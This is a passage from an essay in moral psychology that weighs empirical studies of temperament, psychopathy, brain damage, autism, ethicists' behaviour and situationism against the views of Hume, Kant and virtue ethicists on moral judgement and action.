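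The figures also don't show how the genes work. If a child's inherited irritability leads people to treat him badly, and this makes him quick to see himself as a victim, the whole effect counts as genetic in a twin study. The Norwegian study also found that twins' shared upbringing explains little of the variation, but it covered only one generation, whose childhoods may have been fairly similar.

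The tendencies explain less about people's answers than their heritability suggests. Together with a further factor that probably reflects wording, they account for about 40% of the variation in answers to an average question. Their links with personality are also weak. Agreeableness correlated at −0.17 with the opportunistic tendency and −0.12 with the principled tendency, so agreeable people were slightly less bothered by injustice in general. The principled tendency was almost unrelated to how often people said they gave money or blood or helped in similar ways (0.05), although that measure was unreliable.

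### Whether philosophers' traits predict their theories

James's claim was about philosophers, whose years of examining arguments might make them less influenced by temperament than other people. The largest direct test here is Yaden and Anderson's *The psychology of philosophy* (2021). They analysed answers from 314 philosophers, mostly professors, to 30 questions on subjects from free will to ethics, and compared them with short measures of personality and other traits.

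The survey found no link between any Big Five trait and any philosophical view after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each trait was tested against 70 views, so at the usual standard of evidence, chance alone would produce about three or four links per trait. The correction removes most of these flukes but also makes real links easy to miss. With 314 people, only a correlation of about 0.19 or more would pass the corrected test. If the true correlation between agreeableness and some view were 0.1, the survey would detect it only about one time in twenty. It also had just two questions for each trait. The result therefore counts against James's claim that temperament is a stronger influence than argument, but doesn't rule out a modest influence.

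One link with ethics remained. Philosophers who were more interested in numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists (0.22) and less likely to favour virtue ethics (−0.25). Consequentialism had no significant link with self-rated numerical ability (0.07) or with performance on a short test of whether people check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong (also 0.07).

So consequentialists may like graphs a little more than their colleagues do, a difference that accounts for about 5% of the variation. An interest in graphs is hardly a temperament, and it could result from accepting consequentialism. Someone who comes to believe that Colin should give where his money does most good has a new reason to read tables of charities' results.

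The lack of a link with the reflection test contrasts with studies by Nick Byrd and others. Yaden and Anderson cite these studies as finding that people who reason more deliberately make different moral judgements. Earlier studies also found more links with personality. Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely reported that extraverted students were more inclined to think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Geoffrey Holtzman found links between neuroticism and answers to the trolley problem among people with philosophy doctorates.

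These results may be compatible, because the earlier studies of personality asked for reactions to particular cases, while Yaden and Anderson asked which theories people accept. An extravert may feel drawn to one verdict on a case and still accept a theory that rejects it, because the arguments for the theory seem better. The studies differ too much in their questions and measures to show whether training in philosophy weakens the influence of personality in this way, though it would be encouraging if it did.

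### Which way the influence runs

A trait may correlate with a judgement because the trait affects the judgement, the judgement affects the trait, or something else affects both. Two experiments that Gawronski and Ng describe show that such correlations can mislead. Men and women with naturally higher testosterone tended to follow norms less closely in dilemmas. But when researchers gave 200 American students a nasal spray of either testosterone or a placebo, those who got testosterone followed norms more closely. An earlier study in French bars found that people with more alcohol in their blood gave more utilitarian answers, but when researchers in Poland decided at random who would drink alcohol, drinking made no difference to the answers.

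Experiments on mood give better evidence that feelings can change judgements. American students who heard happy music followed norms less closely than those who heard neutral music, while sad and angry music had no clear effect. Chinese students followed norms more closely after writing about something that had made them feel guilty, and less closely after writing about envy. Because the students were assigned to tasks at random, the feelings probably caused the differences. But these feelings were temporary, and a lifelong cheerful temperament may affect judgement differently from a brief cheerful mood.

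None of these studies measured temperament in early childhood and then asked the same people for moral judgements as adults. Adult personality is a poor substitute, partly because the questionnaires include some moral content. One leading measure of agreeableness, for example, includes altruism, modesty and straightforwardness (Fowers, Novak and colleagues, 2023, *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*). People who describe themselves as altruistic and straightforward would probably answer moral questions somewhat differently from people who don't.

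Personality scores do not measure character either. Fowers and colleagues point out that virtues need practical wisdom. A generous person has to know when a gift would be welcome and when it would embarrass someone, which an agreeableness score does not measure. A person's choices can also affect their scores. If Colin scores low on agreeableness at forty, he may have been a cold child, or he may have decided at twenty-five that he owed strangers nothing and lived accordingly.

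## Evidence on whether moral judgement leads to action without the right feelings

Colin may accept that he ought to give £4,000 and still keep it. Hume would say that only a feeling or desire can move him to give it, whereas Kant thinks that knowing his duty can be enough. Kant's cold-tempered man is imaginary, but psychologists have studied real people who feel unusually little fear, sympathy or guilt.

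### Fearful and fearless children

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studies conscience mainly by watching children instead of questioning their parents. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes the methods. To measure fearfulness, researchers show a toddler something unfamiliar and slightly threatening and see how tense she becomes. To measure guilt, they hand her a treasured object that they have rigged to break. To see whether she follows rules when nobody is watching, they leave her alone with attractive toys that her mother has forbidden, or with a game that she can hardly win without cheating.

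Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, followed 103 children from the age of two or three. Fearful toddlers had stronger consciences at four if their mothers had disciplined them gently. Kochanska suggests that gentle discipline makes a fearful child just anxious enough to take in the rule, but may hardly bother a fearless one. Fearless toddlers had stronger consciences if they had a secure, responsive relationship with their mothers. When the remaining 90 children were five, only the link for fearless children still held.

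So a child who lacks one feeling may develop a conscience with the help of another, such as affection for a parent. This does not show that reason can replace feeling. It is also a poor test of Kant's view, because a four-year-old who leaves the toys alone may not have judged that touching them is wrong.

Later tests have given the pattern mixed support. Fowles and Kochanska (2000), in *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children*, found it again when they measured fearfulness by the electrical response of the skin, but they used the same children. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, studied two groups of about 100 families. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted better outcomes for relatively fearless children. The second group also included fathers, but the researchers found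 no such effect for fathers.

Researchers outside Kochanska's group have found less support. Cornell and Frick (2007), in *The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles in the Association Between Behavioral Inhibition*, compared 87 American preschoolers whom teachers had identified as unusually inhibited or uninhibited. The inhibited children showed more guilt and empathy regardless of how their parents treated them. Uninhibited children showed more guilt if their mothers were authoritarian and less if discipline was inconsistent, so firmness may matter as well as warmth. But the mothers rated both their own parenting and their children's guilt, and strict mothers may be quicker to see guilt.

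For *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* (2021), López-Romero, Cutrín and colleagues had parents rate 2,266 Spanish children. Fearless children had less guilt and empathy a year later (a standardised effect of −0.33), while children with warm parents had more (0.22). The researchers say their results largely agree with earlier work, but warmth mattered very slightly less for fearless children, the reverse of Kochanska's finding. Most of the parents described themselves as very warm, so the study could easily have missed what happens to a fearless child with a cold parent. The link between fearlessness and weaker guilt therefore looks fairly secure, but the idea that a warm bond makes up for fearlessness looks less secure.

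Self-control has a separate role. Kochanska and Aksan report that fearfulness is linked to guilt, but that effortful control, the ability to hold back an impulse and do something else, is the main temperamental support for good conduct. Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, had 82 German children press a button to show which way a car on a computer screen was facing, unless a red traffic light appeared. Children who could stop themselves more quickly had also internalized rules more, according to their mothers.

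This suggests that Colin's standing order may depend less on his sympathy than on his self-control. If so, even a person who acts from duty relies on temperament in the broad sense, which includes self-control. That is compatible with Kant's view that people need to acquire strength to do their duty. But self-control doesn't give a person moral aims, since a burglar can have it too.

### Psychopaths and moral rules

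Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include lack of empathy and guilt, manipulativeness and poor impulse control. If psychopaths understand morality but ignore it, their conduct is strong evidence that moral judgement leads to action only with the help of feeling. The evidence is weaker if they do not understand morality.

Psychologists have often tested this by asking whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. From about the age of three, children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995, James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to draw the distinction, and tended to say that breaking any of the rules would be wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair thought they saw all rules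 as conventions and were exaggerating their respect for them in the hope of release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that one could equally conclude that they see all rules as moral.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate. They gave 109 prisoners a list of offences and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse at picking these out. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

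Levy objects that Aharoni and his colleagues asked prisoners what most people would think, whereas Blair had asked for the prisoners' own views. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, as we would expect if they were working out how other people use moral words. Prisoners with more of the emotional features of psychopathy also did worse. Levy may be right that some psychopaths know the rules without believing in them, but this is an unconfirmed prediction about how they would answer better questions.

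Other tests of moral judgement have not settled the matter. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either. They discuss a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders answered dilemmas much as other people did. Cima's group concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. Similarly, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, linked psychopathic traits to what people said they would do, but not to what they judged acceptable.

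However, the dilemmas may be testing the wrong thing, because someone can learn that killing is generally wrong without grasping what is bad about frightening people. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that when researchers asked about causing fear separately from causing injury, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harms more leniently than other prisoners did. So psychopaths seem to know most moral rules, but some probably poorly understand why other people's suffering matters.

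### Patients with brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps connect emotions with decisions. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost much of this region in an operation to remove a tumour. He was still highly intelligent, but he could not keep a job, went bankrupt after an unwise business venture and divorced twice. When researchers later gave him moral and social problems on paper, he reasoned about them normally.

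EVR's case seems to show that people can still reason about morality when their conduct has badly deteriorated, but most of his mistakes were imprudent rather than wicked, so it is better evidence about practical judgement in general. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied, stole, neglected their children and reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. Perhaps people need normal emotions to learn morality but can still state what they have learned if they lose those emotions later, though two patients are too few to establish this.

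In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared six adults who had damage to this region with healthy people and with patients who had damage elsewhere. The six were much more willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several, as in the dilemma about the crying baby. They answered normally when the harm was less direct or the killing was plainly selfish. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar pattern that year in a different group of patients.

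Many readers took this to mean that people become utilitarian when they lose their emotions. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that many of the dilemmas did not set a utilitarian answer against a deontological one. The patients also still had emotions. In another experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had them play a game in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, although someone unemotionally calculating their own gain would have taken the money.

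### Whether these cases refute rationalism

Moral rationalists hold that moral judgement comes from reason, and many add that reason can move people to act on it. Shaun Nichols (2002) used psychopathy to argue against the first claim. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If moral judgement came from reason alone, people could be bad at it only because they reasoned badly.
2. Psychopaths are bad at it.
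3. But they seem to reason about as well as other people.
4. So moral judgement depends on something besides reason, probably an emotional response to suffering.

Aharoni's results cast doubt on the second step, although Nichols can reply that predicting other people's answers is not making a moral judgement. Heidi Maibom (2005) disputed the third step. She argued that psychopaths reason badly about what to do, because they ignore whatever lies outside their immediate goal and keep making choices that no longer bring rewards. This is a good reply if reason includes pursuing one's own aims sensibly. But psychopaths do only slightly worse than other people on laboratory tests of the ability to stop a response, and it is hard to see how so small a difference could explain a lack of remorse.

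Adina Roskies (2003) argued that patients with ventromedial damage are counterexamples to internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. In her view, the patients understand moral words and make ordinary moral judgements, but those judgements do not motivate them. Her evidence was their conduct and the lack of the usual electrical response in their skin when they see disturbing pictures.

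Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients had answered questions about imaginary people. EVR may be able to say what someone in a story ought to do, yet fail to judge during a real quarrel that he ought to apologise now. They also thought there was little evidence that patients injured as adults lack moral motivation. Both points are fair. A skin response is an indirect sign of motivation, and a person can want to apologise without showing one.

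Michael Smith's theory allows another reply. He holds that moral judgements motivate people only so far as they are rational, so if the patients are irrational, their lack of motivation is no counterexample. Roskies anticipated this kind of reply and objected that if "rational" just means motivated by one's moral judgements, Smith's claim is trivial. He therefore needs an independent test of rationality, and EVR's ruined finances might count as independent evidence of irrationality.

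Experiments alone cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a moral judgement. Kauppinen gives the example of a philosopher who holds that thinking lying is wrong means accepting a norm that prescribes guilt for lying. On that view, someone who accepts no such norm does not think lying is wrong, whatever he says. This gives psychologists something definite to look for, but a philosopher who uses the point to dismiss every apparent counterexample makes his view untestable. Ordinary speakers seem to have a looser standard for moral judgement. When Nichols asked students about a psychopath who says he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, most said that he did understand it was wrong.

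These cases count against the idea that moral judgement always moves people strongly. They count less against Kant, who thought that people often know their duty and fail to do it. He claimed that recognising a duty can be enough to move someone to act. The best evidence for this would be someone who lacked sympathy but acted well because she saw reason to.

### Autism and concern for reasons

Kennett thinks that some autistic people are close to this. In a 2002 paper on autism and empathy, she points out that both psychopaths and autistic people seem to have difficulty with empathy, but only psychopaths tend to be indifferent to morality. Many autistic people try hard to treat others well. Kennett cites autistic writers who describe working out step by step how to be considerate in situations other people handle without thinking. She concludes that, as Kant thought, moral concern rests on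 a concern to act for good reasons, which psychopaths lack.

The main objection to Kennett's argument is that "empathy" covers two abilities. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what someone else is thinking or feeling, but many care as much as anyone once they know that a person is suffering. Blair found that autistic children respond physically to pictures of people in distress. Many psychopaths can read people well enough to manipulate them but are not much troubled by their pain. If that is right, Kennett's examples show that people can be moral without being good at reading minds, but not that they can be moral without sympathy.

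Autistic people also differ greatly from one another. When studies find reduced emotional empathy in autistic people, some researchers attribute it to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Alexithymia is common among autistic people but far from universal, so studying people with an autism diagnosis is an imprecise way to test what happens when sympathy is missing.

Victoria McGeer (2008) adds that a passion for order and consistency is itself an emotional disposition. Kennett could answer that Kant also thought respect for the moral law was a feeling, but one that reason produces. It would be hard to find out whether the feeling or the reasoning comes first in an adult who cares about fairness and reasons carefully about it. Kennett's examples do show that explicit reasoning can replace much of the quick social understanding that other people rely on. Colin, for instance,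 can learn to ask whether a colleague needs help, which he may not notice on his own.

### Whether ethicists behave better

If moral reasoning reliably led to action, we might expect professional ethicists to behave better than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects at universities in five American states. They asked about behaviour such as voting, calling one's mother, answering students' emails, eating meat and giving to charity, and checked some answers against records of what people had done.

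Ethicists held stricter views on some of these subjects but did not clearly behave better on any of them. For example, 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ethicists' opinions were more closely related to their behaviour than the other two groups' were on voting, but less closely on giving to charity. An earlier study by Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books, though nobody knows who takes them.

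Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most subjects. The exception was meat, where ethicists had stricter views and also reported eating less of it.

These surveys do not rule out an effect of moral reasoning, because ethicists might have behaved worse if they had chosen another subject, and all professors reason about morality to some extent. In an experiment that provides better evidence, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then collected receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed eating it and stayed at 52% among the others. So an argument can change what people do, at least for a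 while, though sympathy for animals may have contributed, because the students could also watch a video.

### Seminarians in a hurry

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger, and half about jobs for seminarians. On the way, each passed a man who sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The experimenters had told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time and some that they had minutes to spare. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late.

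Students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that thinking about the parable made no difference, as readers often conclude. The effect of hurry is also uncertain. Only ten students were late, and one of them helped, so the true rate of helping among late students could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

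Batson and colleagues ran a related experiment in 1978. Hurried students usually stopped if they thought their arrival mattered little to the experimenter, but rarely did if they thought it mattered a lot. This suggests that many of the seminarians failed to stop because they felt an obligation to the person waiting for them, not because they were callous. They may still have chosen badly, since helping a man who might be seriously ill matters more than arriving on time for a talk.

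### Doris's challenge to virtue ethics

John Doris used experiments like this against virtue ethics in *Lack of Character* (2002). As Kauppinen notes, virtue ethics assumes that character traits exist. Doris's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A virtue such as compassion is a trait that shows itself reliably in many different kinds of situation.
2. If many people had such traits, small changes in a situation would seldom decide whether they did something important.
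3. Small changes often do decide this.
4. So few people have such traits.

He accepts that people differ, but thinks their traits are narrow, so that someone who is honest in examinations may not be honest about money. In a study of thousands of American schoolchildren in the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that a child's honesty in one kind of test had an average correlation of only 0.23 with honesty in another.

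That figure is low for predicting a single act, but behaviour averaged over many situations is more predictable. If *r* is the correlation between behaviour in any two situations, the correlation between a person's averages over two sets of *n* situations is *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23 and ten situations in each set, it is about 0.75. We might therefore be unable to predict whether Wanda will stop for one stranger, but be fairly sure that she will help more often than Colin over a year. Kochanska and Aksan found that children's conduct was consistent across situations, although the underlying tendencies explained less than half of the variation in any one test.

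Doris accepts that averages are more stable, but replies that virtue ethics needs more than stable averages, since a man who is faithful to his wife on average is not faithful. The reply is strong for duties that allow no exceptions but weaker for generosity, because a generous person does not have to give every time.

Some of the experiments are also weaker evidence than they once seemed. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone box helped a woman pick up some papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing. Doris gave this result a lot of weight, but other researchers failed to repeat it. In Darley and Batson's study, the correlation between hurry and helping was about 0.4, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Gopal Sreenivasan adds that a fair test of a trait should observe a person more than once, in situations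 that she herself sees as calling for it.

Many defenders of virtue ethics accept that few people have virtues, since Aristotle also thought full virtue was rare. Doris answers that they then lose one of their main advantages over Kantians and utilitarians. Critics of moral systems often turn to virtue ethics because it seems to start from real human psychology. If hardly anyone can become reliably compassionate, the virtuous person is an idealised agent too, and telling Colin to act as she would may be no more useful than telling him to act like Hare's archangel.

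The objection is strongest against using the virtuous person as a model. Doris imagines someone whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by an attractive colleague with an obvious romantic interest in him. If he trusts his own character, he may accept, confident that he will behave. Doris thinks he should stay at home, because it is easier to avoid a temptation than to resist it. A virtue ethicist can agree, since practical wisdom includes knowing how far to trust oneself. She can also hold that the seminarians fell short of the standard of compassion, while advising them to set out early enough to stop and help.
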